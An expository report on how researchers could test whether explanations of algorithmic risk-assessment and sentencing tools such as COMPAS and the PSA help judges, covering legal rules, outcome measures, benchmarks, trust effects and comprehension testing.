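# Testing whether explanations of algorithmic sentencing tools help judges: experiments, field studies and expert feedback

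## Sentencing tools, their explanations and the claims to be tested

A risk assessment instrument is a scoring tool that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend or to miss a court date. In the United States, probation and parole departments first used these tools to plan supervision and treatment, and courts later adopted them for sentencing. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023) lists 27 states that use some form of risk assessment at sentencing and six more where at least one county uses or permits it.

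A judge who reads a tool's score often cannot see how the tool produced it. A common remedy is to attach an explanation, meaning information about why the tool gave that output in that case. Lawmakers and designers tend to assume that explanations help judges. Testing this assumption means answering several smaller empirical questions.

### What the judge receives

The score usually appears in a pre-sentence report, which a probation or corrections officer writes about the defendant's history and circumstances. The score may be a bare number or a category such as "high risk". Some tools add a recommendation, such as probation instead of prison.

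The best-known instrument is COMPAS, which the company Northpointe, now Equivant, designed for corrections departments. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2016 ruling in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, reprinted by FindLaw, describes its output as three bars, each running from one to ten, for pretrial risk, general reoffending and violent reoffending. A separate part covers needs such as housing and treatment for substance abuse. Northpointe treats the weights as a trade secret, and this secrecy, more than complexity, keeps judges from seeing how the tool works. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, reports that attempts to reconstruct COMPAS point to something close to a simple sum of weighted factors.

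Virginia's nonviolent risk assessment covers a narrower group, people convicted of low-level drug, larceny and fraud offences. It predicts whether they will be convicted of a new felony within three years. Defendants who score below a cutoff count as low risk and become candidates for a sentence outside jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac measured the tool's accuracy with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. The tool's AUC was 0.579, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Their own machine-learning model, with many more inputs, reached only 0.591, so the low figure probably reflects how alike these defendants are. Virginia switched to a different version after 2013. Explaining a weak prediction does not make it more accurate, but at best helps a judge see how little to rely on it.

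The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is used for pretrial release, not sentencing, but it appears often in research on judges. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (Yacoby, Green and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works. The PSA uses nine factors: the defendant's age, the pending charge and seven measures of past contact with the criminal justice system. It produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of a new arrest and one for the risk of missing a hearing, plus a yes-or-no flag for violence. A matrix then turns the two scores into a recommendation, from release without conditions upwards. Local officials choose the recommendation in each cell, so the same scores can produce different advice in different counties. An explanation of the PSA's advice therefore has to cover both the statistical scoring and the local policy.

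Other tools predict the sentence itself. Rodger, Lensen and Betkier (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Assault Sentence Prediction in New Zealand*, trained a model on the text of 302 assault decisions. The model assigns a weight to each word or short phrase and adds the weights up. Those weights serve as the explanation. For example, the word "sexual" sharply increases the predicted sentence. On cases held back from training, the model's predictions were off by 11.76 months on average.

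The New Zealand model's predictions can only be compared with what a judge did, and as Rodger and colleagues point out, nobody knows which sentence would have been correct. "Missed" therefore means something different here than it does for a risk score, which concerns an event that either happens or does not. The model also takes finished judgments as input, which contain the judge's own analysis as well as the facts, and a judge who has not yet written the decision has no such text to give it. It is a proof of concept, some way from a courtroom aid, and evidence about explaining it would not apply to risk scores without further argument.

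### One defendant, four additions

A hypothetical 26-year-old man is convicted of stealing tools from a warehouse. He has a job and two earlier felony convictions, and a court once revoked his probation. A hypothetical sentencing tool gives him 10 points out of 20. It classes scores of 8 or less as low risk and recommends probation for them, and it recommends custody for higher scores.

| What the judge sees | Text for this defendant |
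|---|---|
| Output alone | 10 of 20 points. Medium risk. Recommendation: custody. |
| Feature attribution | Age under 30: +4. Two earlier felony convictions: +4. Revoked probation: +3. Current offence of theft: +1. In work: −2. |
| Counterfactual explanation | With one earlier felony conviction instead of two, he would score 8. Low risk. Recommendation: probation. |
| Warning | The score describes people with similar records. It cannot identify a particular person who will reoffend. |
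| Written rationale | He has kept offending despite supervision, and his age adds to the risk. Custody would give him the structure that probation did not. |

The feature attribution lists which facts raised or lowered the score and, in this example, by how much. A judge can see that age adds four of the ten points and ask whether it should count against this man. COMPAS reports explain less. The report in the Wisconsin case listed 21 questions with their answers, one of which recorded 12 earlier arrests. The defendant could check these inputs, but neither he nor the judge could see how much each one counted.

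A counterfactual explanation identifies a small change in the record that would have changed the output. Yacoby and colleagues give the standard formal definition. Let x be the defendant's actual record, f the tool, and y′ some output other than the one he got. The explanation is the altered record x′ that solves

$$\operatorname{argmin}_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y'$$

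where d measures the distance between two records. In words: of all the records that would have produced the other output, take the one closest to his. If d simply counts changed entries, our defendant has three equally close alternatives. One conviction fewer brings him to 8 points, a clean probation history to 7, and a thirtieth birthday to 6. Somebody has to decide which of these to print, and a judge who reads about the birthday may well react differently from one who reads about the conviction.

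The warning would be the same for every defendant, so a judge cannot learn from it whether this score is wrong. The written rationale is the easiest of the four to read and probably the riskiest. Its last sentence is about what custody would do for the man, which the tool never estimated. Yacoby and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which explanations raised people's trust even when the advice was wrong or the explanation misdescribed the algorithm.

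### The five links

For any of these additions to help, five things have to happen.

1. The explanation reaches the judge. An officer may have it on screen while the judge gets only the category.
2. The judge reads it, in a hearing with little time and a thick file.
3. The judge understands it, and can say correctly what it means and what it does not mean.
4. It changes how the judge weighs the advice. That could mean more weight in one case and less in another.
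5. The decision gets better, by some standard that somebody has set beforehand.

Each link is a separate claim and needs its own test. Losses also accumulate from one link to the next. If nine in ten judges receive the explanation, seven in ten of those read it, and six in ten of the readers understand it, then fewer than four in ten judges (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.378) can use it. A study that measures only the sentences judges impose may therefore find no effect.

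Yacoby and colleagues found two obstacles to judges using counterfactual explanations of PSA recommendations. They showed the explanations to eight sitting state judges, who reasoned aloud as they decided fictional bail cases. At first the judges mistook the hypothetical changes for real facts about the defendant. Once they understood the explanations, they set them aside because they saw their job as deciding about the actual person in front of them. A record of the decisions alone would have shown no effect, without revealing either obstacle. The group was small, but the judges' responses were consistent.

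An explanation can also change a judge's decision without being understood. A judge who does not understand the arithmetic may still find it reassuring and follow the advice more readily. A researcher who measured only the change in decisions might count this as a success.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions that are often confused: how well the tool predicts, whether it predicts better than a judge, and how its advice changes judges' decisions. A good result on one does not imply a good result on the others. Research on explanations makes a narrower comparison between judges who receive only the advice and judges who receive the same advice with an explanation. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the tools themselves have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, so adding explanations may make only a small difference.

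### What the law assumes

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two of five charges that arose from a drive-by shooting. COMPAS rated him high on all three of its risk measures. His pre-sentence report cautioned that risk scores are not meant to determine how severe a sentence is or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor still cited the scores in argument, and the trial judge ruled out probation, citing the risk tools, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history.

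The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *State v. Loomis* but limited how judges may use COMPAS scores. Judges may consider a score when they divert low-risk people from prison, assess whether someone can live safely under supervision, or set the terms of probation. They may not use it to decide whether a person goes to prison or for how long, and they may not rely on it alone to decide whether someone can be supervised safely. They must also state other factors that independently support the sentence.

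Every pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score must, in addition, carry written cautions. The judge must learn that:

- the company has kept the weights secret;
- the scores identify high-risk groups and not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have raised the question whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin;
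- its designers built it for corrections decisions, not for sentencing.

All five are warnings, and none explains why Loomis scored high. The first almost amounts to a notice that no explanation is available. Even so, the court expected the cautions to "enable courts to better assess" the score's accuracy and the weight it deserves. It quoted the legal scholar Cecelia Klingele, who had argued that officials unaware of the tools' limits are likely to misuse them. Even if she is right, officials who know the limits may still use the tools badly. Experimenters have since tested such cautions on lay participants.

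The ruling raises a further difficulty for measuring the tool's influence. The trial judge later stated that the sentence would have been exactly the same without the score, and the Supreme Court accepted this. A concurring justice wrote that courts may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. Researchers use "reliance" more neutrally, to mean the degree to which advice changes a decision, and by that measure a judge whose sentence would have been identical did not rely on the tool. The tool can therefore be useful only when it changes a sentence, which is also when its use is legally riskiest. A judge's own recollection is poor evidence of whether the score changed the sentence, and a comparison with judges who decide the same case without the score is much better evidence.

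Annex III of the EU AI Act lists certain AI systems that help judicial authorities apply the law to facts as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it automatically, and override the system. Under Article 86, a person affected by a decision may ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use AI, notes that this right extends to decisions a human makes on the basis of AI output. An explanation written to satisfy Article 86 might help a defendant prepare an appeal without helping the judge, so the two duties need to be tested separately.

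The two duties now start at different times. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the main high-risk requirements for Annex III systems, including human oversight, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems intended for public authorities and already in use before that date, providers and deployers have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless the design changes significantly. The right to an explanation, in Article 86, belongs to a different chapter. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general start date of 2 August 2026 still holds except where a provision has its own date, and the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* gives no later date for that chapter. The right therefore already applies, at least formally. Its practical effect before December 2027 is less clear, because the rules that classify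 a system as high-risk have also been postponed.

### Why bail studies are the nearest evidence, and where they stop

Much of the research on judges and risk scores concerns bail, the decision whether to release a defendant before trial and on what conditions. This is the closest evidence available for many questions about sentencing, because judges make both decisions, often from the same criminal record, and the tools are built in similar ways. Bail is also easier to study because the decision depends largely on predicting whether a defendant will come to court or be arrested again, and for those released the outcome is usually clear within months.

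Prediction is only part of a judge's job at sentencing. The Wisconsin court listed deterrence, rehabilitation, retribution and segregation as the purposes of a sentence, and called a risk tool a "poor fit" for deciding its length and severity. A judge who overrides an accurate score at a bail hearing has probably made a worse prediction, but a sentencing judge may rightly override the same score because the crime was grave or because prison would be disproportionate.

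Explanations have the same problem. Earlier convictions raise a risk score and also count separately in sentencing law, so a feature attribution that highlights them could lead a judge to count them twice. Youth raises predicted risk, but a judge may think it lessens blame. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges in Virginia gave young defendants shorter sentences than older defendants with the same score. Researchers studying bail decisions have little reason to look for either problem.

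Sentencing decisions also take a different form from release decisions. Yacoby and colleagues gave their judges six release options, whereas Loomis could have received any sentence up to seventeen and a half years. In New Zealand, as Rodger and colleagues describe, a judge sentencing for grievous bodily harm first picks a starting point within a band, such as five to ten years, based on facts like premeditation and cruelty. The judge then adjusts it for the offender's circumstances, such as an early guilty plea. An explanation might change the length of a sentence by months without changing the choice between prison and probation, and a study built around release or detention cannot detect that effect.

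Bail evidence therefore applies best to the early links, such as whether judges understand an explanation. If judges misread a counterfactual explanation at a bail hearing, they will probably misread it at sentencing. Bail findings on how much weight judges give the advice are a weaker guide, because a sentencing judge has more to weigh it against. Bail studies offer very little evidence on whether explanations improve sentencing decisions until someone has settled what a better sentence would be.

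## Deciding what counts as a better sentencing decision

Two judges might disagree about how to sentence the man who stole tools from the warehouse, one choosing eighteen months' probation and the other nine months in custody, and nobody can look up which sentence is right. If he doesn't reoffend on probation, the judge who chose it seems to have assessed his risk well, but the theft may still have deserved custody. Reoffending is also hard to measure. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that studies usually count new arrests or convictions, which leave out unreported crimes and depend partly on how many police officers an area has.

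Researchers therefore have to choose a standard, and should do so before collecting data. Otherwise they can measure many things and report whichever came out well. Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023), in *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, show how easily this could happen. They asked 559 online workers in the United States to estimate the risk that real pretrial defendants would reoffend. Five groups saw a tool's score, four of them with some kind of explanation.

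Besides measuring accuracy, Ibrahim and colleagues ran five checks in each of the five groups, such as whether participants could tell how accurate or how fair the tool was. One check, whether people relied more on the tool when it was more accurate, was positive in every group, including the one without an explanation. Of the other twenty results, two were positive. Participants who saw varied counterfactual explanations could judge the tool's accuracy, and those who saw a full feature attribution could judge its fairness. Twenty tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold produce one false positive on average if there are no real effects, so two positive results are weak evidence. The researchers published all the results, which matters because either positive result could have been mistaken for proof that an explanation format works if it had been published alone.

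Participants also need to know how their decisions will be scored. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) argues that researchers cannot call people's decisions worse or biased if they never gave those people the information used to score them. Suppose a judge thinks her task is to pass a just sentence, while the researcher scores her on reoffending. If she imprisons a low-risk man for a grave assault, the researcher will wrongly count her decision as an error.

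The paper also discusses the "value collapse" objection, that a clearly stated target can narrow people's behaviour in harmful ways. A judge told by a researcher to minimise reoffending is no longer sentencing as she would in court. To avoid this, researchers can ask her first for the probability of a new felony within three years and then for the sentence, and score only the probability against what happened. They can also describe how an explanation shifts sentences, as long as they do not call the shift an improvement.

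### Accuracy of the risk estimate

The usual measure for a probability is the Brier score,

$$(f - o)^2$$

where f is the forecast, between 0 and 1, and o is the outcome: 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Say a judge puts the warehouse thief's chance of a new felony at 70 per cent, and he commits one. The score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. She gives another defendant a 20 per cent chance, and that defendant also commits a felony. The score is now (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. The error is less than three times as large but costs seven times as much, because squaring makes confident mistakes expensive.

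Exaggerating also worsens the judge's expected Brier score. If she believes the true chance is p and reports f, that score is p(f − 1)² + (1 − p)f², which is lowest (best) when f = p. If p = 0.7, she expects a score of 0.21 from answering honestly and 0.30 from claiming certainty. The Brier score is therefore a sensible basis for paying participants, as laboratory studies of risk prediction commonly do. But the payment rule encourages honest answers only if participants understand it, and many may not.

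Ibrahim and colleagues subtracted each Brier score from 1 and averaged the results, so a higher score is better. The judge's two forecasts above would score (0.91 + 0.36) / 2 = 0.635. A person who answered "50 per cent" for every defendant, without reading any of the files, would score 0.75. The participants averaged 0.74 and the tool 0.80. The differences between groups in that experiment are therefore all between scores close to 0.75.

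Researchers cannot infer a judge's risk estimate from the sentence alone, because a long sentence may reflect either a high estimate of risk or the seriousness of the crime. Economists call this the omitted payoff problem, because the judge cares about things that the researcher's measure leaves out. It is the main reason to ask judges for their risk estimates separately.

### How much of the tool's advantage people capture

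A raw accuracy score does not show whether people made good use of the tool. The gain ratio compares the improvement in one arm, meaning one of the groups in an experiment, with the improvement the tool alone would bring:

$$\text{Gain}_t = \frac{S_t - S_B}{S_R - S_B}$$

Here S_t is the average prediction score in arm t, S_B is the average in a baseline arm without the tool, and S_R is the tool's own score. A gain of 0 means people did no better than the baseline, and a gain of 1 means they matched the tool.

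In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, the tool scored 0.80 and participants who saw only its score reached 0.76. The published gains imply a baseline of about 0.71. Participants therefore achieved (0.76 − 0.71) / (0.80 − 0.71) = 0.05 / 0.09, or about 56%, of the improvement they would have made by matching the tool.

| What participants saw with the defendant's profile | Prediction score | Gain |
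|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Score and full feature attribution | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Score and the strongest feature in each direction | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Score and counterfactuals that could change any feature | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Score and counterfactuals limited to three features | 0.74 | 0.38 |

All four explanation arms did significantly better than the baseline, but none did significantly better than the score alone. Their gains were between 0.02 and 0.18 lower than the gain in the score-only arm. Without that arm, researchers would have credited the explanations with the improvement over the baseline.

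The ratio has two weaknesses. First, when the tool is barely better than people, the denominator is close to zero, so small differences produce a large gain. With a baseline of 0.71 and a tool at 0.72, an arm that reached 0.73 would have a gain of 2. This could easily happen with a tool as weak as Virginia's. Second, a person who copies the tool every time has a gain of exactly 1. A high gain can therefore reflect complete deference, and a researcher needs a separate measure of influence to detect it.

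### The outcomes nobody can observe

Researchers need the outcome of each case to calculate both Brier scores and gains. In a working court, they can see whether someone reoffends only if that person was free, which is known as the selective labels problem.

This hypothetical example has two comparable groups of 100 defendants. Judges see only the score in one group, and the score with an explanation in the other. In each group, 40 people would reoffend if free. A real researcher could not fill in two of the table's rows.

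| | Score alone | Score and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Jailed | 50 | 70 |
| Jailed, would have reoffended (unobservable) | 30 | 36 |
| Jailed, would not have reoffended (unobservable) | 20 | 34 |
| Free | 50 | 30 |
| Free and reoffended | 10 | 4 |
| Free and did not reoffend | 40 | 26 |
| Reoffending rate among those free | 20% | 13% |

With the explanation, judges jailed twenty more people, of whom six would have reoffended and fourteen would not. If a correct decision means jailing someone who would have reoffended or freeing someone who would not, the number of correct decisions fell from 70 to 62. Someone who compared only the last row would see reoffending fall by a third and miss that the explanation made judges harsher and less accurate.

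Assuming that jailed people would have behaved like free ones gives a wrong estimate of how many would have reoffended, because judges jail people partly for reasons that are missing from the data, such as a threat made in the courtroom. In the score-only group, the assumption implies that 20 per cent of the 50 jailed defendants, or 10 people, would have reoffended, but the true number is 30. Matching on the risk score reduces the error but does not remove it. Stevenson and Doleac used this method when they simulated what Virginia's tool would have achieved, so Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat that simulation as more tentative.

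Kleinberg and colleagues used a stronger approach in their 2018 study of bail decisions. The court assigned cases to judges at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. The researchers could therefore use the records of defendants released by lenient judges to estimate what similar defendants jailed by strict judges would have done. For people whom even the most lenient judges jailed, they simulated outcomes under a range of assumptions. They also chose a setting where the law required judges to consider only flight and rearrest, so leaving out judges' other goals mattered less than it would at sentencing. Randomised trials in courts also have missing outcomes, and need their own statistical methods to handle them.

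Most prisoners are eventually released, and researchers can then record whether they reoffend. But by then they are older and have been through prison, so the record reflects the effects of the sentence as well as the risk the judge was estimating. Experiments with past cases can use people whose outcomes are known, but those people were all free at some point, so the sample leaves out many of the defendants whom judges thought too dangerous to release.

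### Consistency and disparity

Most people would agree that a sentence should not depend on which judge hears the case, and consistency between judges can be measured without data on outcomes. In an experiment, every judge can sentence the same written case, called a vignette, and the spread of their sentences shows how consistent they are. In court, random assignment makes judges' caseloads comparable, and studies using this method have found extreme variation between the decisions of asylum and immigration judges.

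Consistency alone is a poor target, since judges who all follow the same bad recommendation are perfectly consistent. Some of the variation between judges also comes from their values. A strict judge accepts jailing more people who would have stayed out of trouble, while a lenient judge accepts more new crimes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat this as a preference for one kind of error over another, not necessarily a bias. An explanation that moves both judges towards the middle changes the balance between two legitimate preferences, and whether that is an improvement is a political question.

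Disparity between groups has several definitions, and they conflict. Suppose 50 of 100 people in group A would reoffend, and 20 of 100 in group B. Judges treat 50 people in group A as high risk, of whom 30 would reoffend, and 20 people in group B, of whom 12 would. In both groups, 60 per cent of those treated as high risk would reoffend, so there is no disparity under the definition called predictive parity. There is a disparity under a second definition, which compares how often judges wrongly treat people who would not reoffend as high risk. They do so for 20 of 50 such people in group A, or 40 per cent, and 8 of 80 in group B, or 10 per cent. Except in special cases, such as equal rates of reoffending, no set of predictions can satisfy both definitions. A researcher who chose between them after seeing the results could report whichever conclusion was more convenient.

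The results of Ibrahim and colleagues also depend on what counts as a better decision. Participants lowered the tool's scores more for Black defendants than for white defendants. This gap was smallest when they saw the score alone (0.15) and largest when they saw counterfactual explanations that could change any feature (0.59). Yet no explanation significantly reduced the difference between the two groups' false positive rates (the share of harmless people whom participants rated as high risk). One participant wrote that they lowered the tool's scores because they expected it to be racist. Whether such corrections make decisions fairer depends on how biased the tool was.

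In a sentencing experiment, researchers can test for racial bias more cleanly by changing only the defendant's race in an otherwise identical vignette and comparing the sentences. This isolates how judges respond to the defendant's stated race, but it takes the criminal record as given, including any effect of biased policing on that record.

### Guidelines, reasons and appeals

Where a jurisdiction has sentencing guidelines, a researcher can count how many sentences fall within them. This is inexpensive and works in every case, including those that end in prison. However, it assumes that the guideline is right for each case, and judges may depart from it precisely because a case is unusual. The count also misses real effects within wide ranges. In New Zealand's five-to-ten-year band for grievous bodily harm, for example, an explanation could move a judge's starting point from six years to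 nine without changing the count.

Written reasons show more of the judge's thinking. Raters who do not know which arm a judge was in can mark whether the judge addresses the score, mentions the relevant facts and justifies any departure from the recommendation. But the reasons may not describe how the judge decided. In an experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, Dhami and Ayton (2001) modelled bail decisions and found that a two-factor rule was the best fit for 75.5 per cent of participants, although judges say they weigh many factors. A feature attribution makes this problem worse because it gives the judge a list of factors to copy into the reasons, which would then improve even if the decision stayed the same.

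Reversal on appeal is a limited measure of a sentencing decision, even though other judges have examined the decision. Appeals are slow, many defendants never appeal, and most experiments would have too few reversals to compare. Appeal courts also mostly consider whether a sentence was lawful, and many different sentences can be lawful for the same crime. The Wisconsin Supreme Court, for example, upheld Loomis's sentence without having to decide whether it was the best one.

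### The average judge as a benchmark

If no one knows the correct sentence, researchers can ask many judges and use their average as a benchmark. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) did this by giving two fictional cases involving rape and violence to 123 retired judges and to GPT, Gemini and Claude. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The paper calls this average a "conservative benchmark" and suggests that models which do better against it are "closer to any plausible ground truth".

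One reason to use the judges' average sentence as a benchmark is that it is never further from the correct sentence than the judges are on average. But a model can be closer to the benchmark than the judges are and still be further from the correct sentence. Suppose three judges give 24, 36 and 48 months, which average 36, and a model gives 37 months every time. The model is one month from the average, while the judges are eight months from it on average. If the correct sentence is 24 months, the model misses by 13 months and the judges by an average of 12.

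The more serious objection is that the benchmark counts any bias the judges share as correct. Vignette experiments with professional judges have found bias against members of other groups and anchoring, in which a number mentioned earlier pulls the decision towards it. If a prosecutor's demand pulled most judges up to 36 months, the benchmark would also be 36 months. An explanation that helped a judge resist the demand and give 24 months would then appear to have caused a 12-month error. This is a problem for research on explanations because one way an explanation might help is by correcting shared mistakes.

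Researchers can reduce the problem by taking the benchmark from a separate panel that has ample time and sees neither the tool nor the prosecutor's figure. This addresses anchoring and haste, but not attitudes the whole profession shares. Two cases are also very few, and a benchmark that works for rape and violence may not work for theft, where probation is a realistic option. With more cases, a panel average is probably the best available standard for the sentence, alongside the Brier score for the risk estimate.

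### Trust and acceptance

Explanations can also make people more willing to accept a ruling, which is easy to mistake for an improvement in the ruling. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a 2026 ResponseSource press release, describes a study of 859 UK adults by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. Participants imagined receiving an unfavourable court decision made with the help of AI. Some read how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and others got no explanation.

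On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one, and emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who read how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who read how it reached its recommendation. The researchers attribute most of the effect on trust to people feeling treated with respect. The release does not give the title of the underlying paper or the wording of the explanations, so the figures are hard to assess in detail.

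The pattern is plausible. *The Importance of Perceived Procedural Justice Among Defendants With a Non-Western Background* surveyed real defendants in Dutch criminal cases that involved no AI. Those who felt more fairly treated trusted judges more and were less inclined to protest against the outcome. This was a correlation. The Irish researchers' experiment is stronger evidence about cause, but its participants had nothing at stake.

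Neither result shows whether the rulings were right. The UK study reports how people given an explanation differed from people without one, but it doesn't report a comparison of sound and unsound rulings, so a well-explained mistake might gain just as much trust. Fewer appeals would then be harmful, because defendants use appeals to get wrong sentences corrected. Reversals would also become a less reliable measure of quality, because if explanations discourage appeals, reversals fall even when judges make as many mistakes as before.

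Researchers distinguish how much people trust a system from appropriate trust, which matches how well the system performs. In two user studies on predictive policing, *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) found that no type of explanation affected any measure of appropriate trust, although explanations that combined several formats received the highest subjective trust ratings in one of the studies. Participants in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues rated most of the explanations as moderately useful, but those who found them more useful did not predict any better.

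A study of acceptance can avoid this confusion by varying both whether the ruling comes with an explanation and whether it contains a mistake that a careful reader could find. If explanations work as lawmakers hope, they should make people less likely to appeal sound rulings and more likely to appeal mistaken ones.

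## Testing whether judges understand an explanation

A judge can use an explanation to catch a mistaken recommendation only if she understands the explanation. Researchers call this comprehension, and it is easier to score than the sentence she imposes. Nobody knows the right sentence for the warehouse thief, but questions about how the tool calculated his 10 points have right answers, because the tool's developers know exactly how it did so.

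To test comprehension, a researcher first writes down the correct reading of the explanation and the misreadings judges are likely to make. She then turns these into questions and compares how judges answer before and after they see the explanation.

### Writing the questions

The thief's feature attribution contains the line "Revoked probation: +3". This means that the revocation added three points to his score, and that without it he would have scored 7 and counted as low risk. A judge might wrongly infer that the revocation makes him 3 per cent more likely to reoffend, or that the score reflects why the court revoked his probation.

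People easily draw conclusions that an explanation does not support. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine laypeople about explanations of a model that predicted whether an applicant would get a higher credit card limit. Participants generally read the explanations correctly, but when asked for something the explanations did not contain, they often made up a plausible answer without noticing. Giving them more explanations, on a dashboard or through a chatbot, did not reliably correct the mistake. In a follow-up with 316 people, a chatbot that stated what the explanation could not establish and then supplied the missing information did help people recognise unsupported conclusions.

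A test for judges therefore needs some questions whose correct answer is that the explanation doesn't settle the matter. These are possible questions about the warehouse thief:

| Question | Correct answer | Misreading it detects |
|---|---|---|
| If no court had ever revoked his probation, what would the tool recommend? | Probation (7 points) | The points have no bearing on the recommendation |
| How many earlier felony convictions does he have? | Two | The hypothetical record in the counterfactual explanation is his real one |
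| Would losing his job make him more likely to reoffend? | The explanation does not settle this | Whatever lowers the score also prevents crime |
| Of 100 people with his score, how many would commit a new felony within three years? | The figure from local data | 10 points out of 20 means 50 per cent |

The answers can depend on which explanation the judge has seen. A judge who has seen only the feature attribution knows that two convictions added four points but cannot work out what a single conviction would have added, while a judge who has seen the counterfactual explanation knows that one fewer conviction would bring the defendant's score to 8. To compare the two groups fairly, a researcher should use questions that both can answer.

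The form of the question matters too. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) distinguishes questions about facts, questions that ask people to predict what the system will do, and questions people answer in their own words. It warns that multiple choice can overstate understanding, because people may guess or recognise an answer they could not have produced. A judge who guesses on three true-or-false questions has a one in eight chance of a perfect score. If eight judges guess, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about two in three.

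### Before and after

Testing judges both before and after they see an explanation helps separate what they learned from what they already knew. But if both tests use the same questions, judges may remember them, and if the questions differ, one test may be easier. *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (2025) tested participants' actual understanding only after the explanation, to avoid biasing them, and notes that measuring how much they learned would require two equally difficult questionnaires.

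If one test is harder than the other, researchers can correct for this by having half the judges take the tests in the opposite order. Suppose that judges score 50 per cent on test A and 60 per cent on test B without an explanation, and that the explanation adds 5 points to either score. If judges see the explanation only for their second test, those who start with A go from 50 to 65, an apparent gain of 15 points. Those who start with B go from 60 to 55, an apparent loss of 5. The two changes average to the true gain of 5 points.

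An early test also shows judges what to look for. After answering a question about the number of convictions, a judge will probably read the counterfactual explanation more carefully than she would in court. *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026), a study of explanations for recommendations, avoided this problem by recording each participant's decision before asking the comprehension questions. A researcher who also needs judges' sentences can record them before asking the questions, and give the early test to a separate, randomly chosen group. Participants in the study could no longer see the explanation when they answered the questions, so their scores partly reflect memory. A judge usually has the report in front of her, so the explanation should stay on the screen during the test.

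### What a score of 4 means

For the PSA, a researcher might ask, "Of 100 released defendants with a score of 4 for new criminal activity, how many would be arrested again before trial?" The scores are only labels for groups of defendants, and the right answer depends on the jurisdiction. A judge who mistakes the score for a fraction, 4 out of 6, might say 67.

The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray* reports that 55 per cent of people with the highest score in the data used to build the PSA were rearrested before trial. In Cook County, Illinois, prosecutors charged only 24 per cent of people with that score with a new offence between October 2017 and December 2018. Part of the gap may come from comparing arrests with charges, and both figures cover only people whom judges released. Even so, a judge who had memorised the developer's figure would probably overestimate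 the risk in Cook County. Official training can also be an unreliable source for the answer. Kentucky's court system taught that people flagged for violence were 17 times more likely to commit it, and called this a mistake after The Appeal asked about it.

Many tools report a category instead of a number, which leaves judges to estimate the number themselves. McPhee, Heilbrun and colleagues (2023), in *What's Risk Got to Do With It*, studied this with 309 juvenile court staff in the United States, of whom 79 per cent were probation officers and 15 per cent judges or magistrates. Each read about a 15-year-old boy arrested for the first time, for simple assault, whose risk was randomly assigned as low, moderate, high or very high. Participants then estimated how likely he was to reoffend within a year, and how likely they were to order or recommend placing him in a residential facility.

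Participants gave higher estimates when the risk category was higher, and those with higher estimates were more willing to remove the boy from his home. But the category had no simple, significant effect on placement decisions. McPhee and colleagues conclude that participants relied on their own interpretation of the category. This fits the results, but people who already favoured placement may have given higher estimates to match. And since "high risk" came with no official percentage, we cannot tell from the study whose estimate was wrong.

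The people McPhee and colleagues excluded are just as informative. There were 221 of them, all of whom had failed questions about basic facts in the vignette, and 123 of them, nearly a quarter of everyone who took part, had missed the boy's risk level. Researchers often exclude such people because they want data from participants who paid attention, but in a study of comprehension, failing to notice the risk level is a result. The failures were also more common among people who had read "very high", so excluding those who failed made the groups less comparable.

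The evidence is mixed on whether stating risk as a percentage or frequency helps. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor found in 2000 that clinicians were more likely to keep a patient in hospital when told that "20 out of 100 patients" like him would be violent than when told that violence was "20% likely". Their paper, *Communicating Violence Risk: Frequency Formats, Vivid Outcomes, and Forensic Settings*, attributes the difference to frequencies being easier to picture. The two statements describe the same risk, so a change in wording alone can affect a decision.

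The largest of these studies with judges, *Communicating violence risk: judicial decision making in involuntary civil commitments*, did not find this effect. In this dissertation on civil commitment, the procedure for confining someone in a psychiatric hospital, 403 American judges each read one of ten vignettes. Among the formats that predicted violence, judges considered categories more useful as evidence than probabilities or frequencies, but no format led to stricter rulings than the others. Fewer than one in five of the judges invited took part. The study did not test which formats judges understood, and they may have valued categories because a category is open to interpretation.

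Judges may also have little use for a number. According to ideas42's *Redesigning NYC's Pretrial Release Assessment* (2021), judges in New York City weighed reasons for and against release rather than treating a defendant's likelihood of returning to court as a statistic. A judge who fails the frequency question could therefore still decide sensibly, and passing it may not mean that a judge uses the figure.

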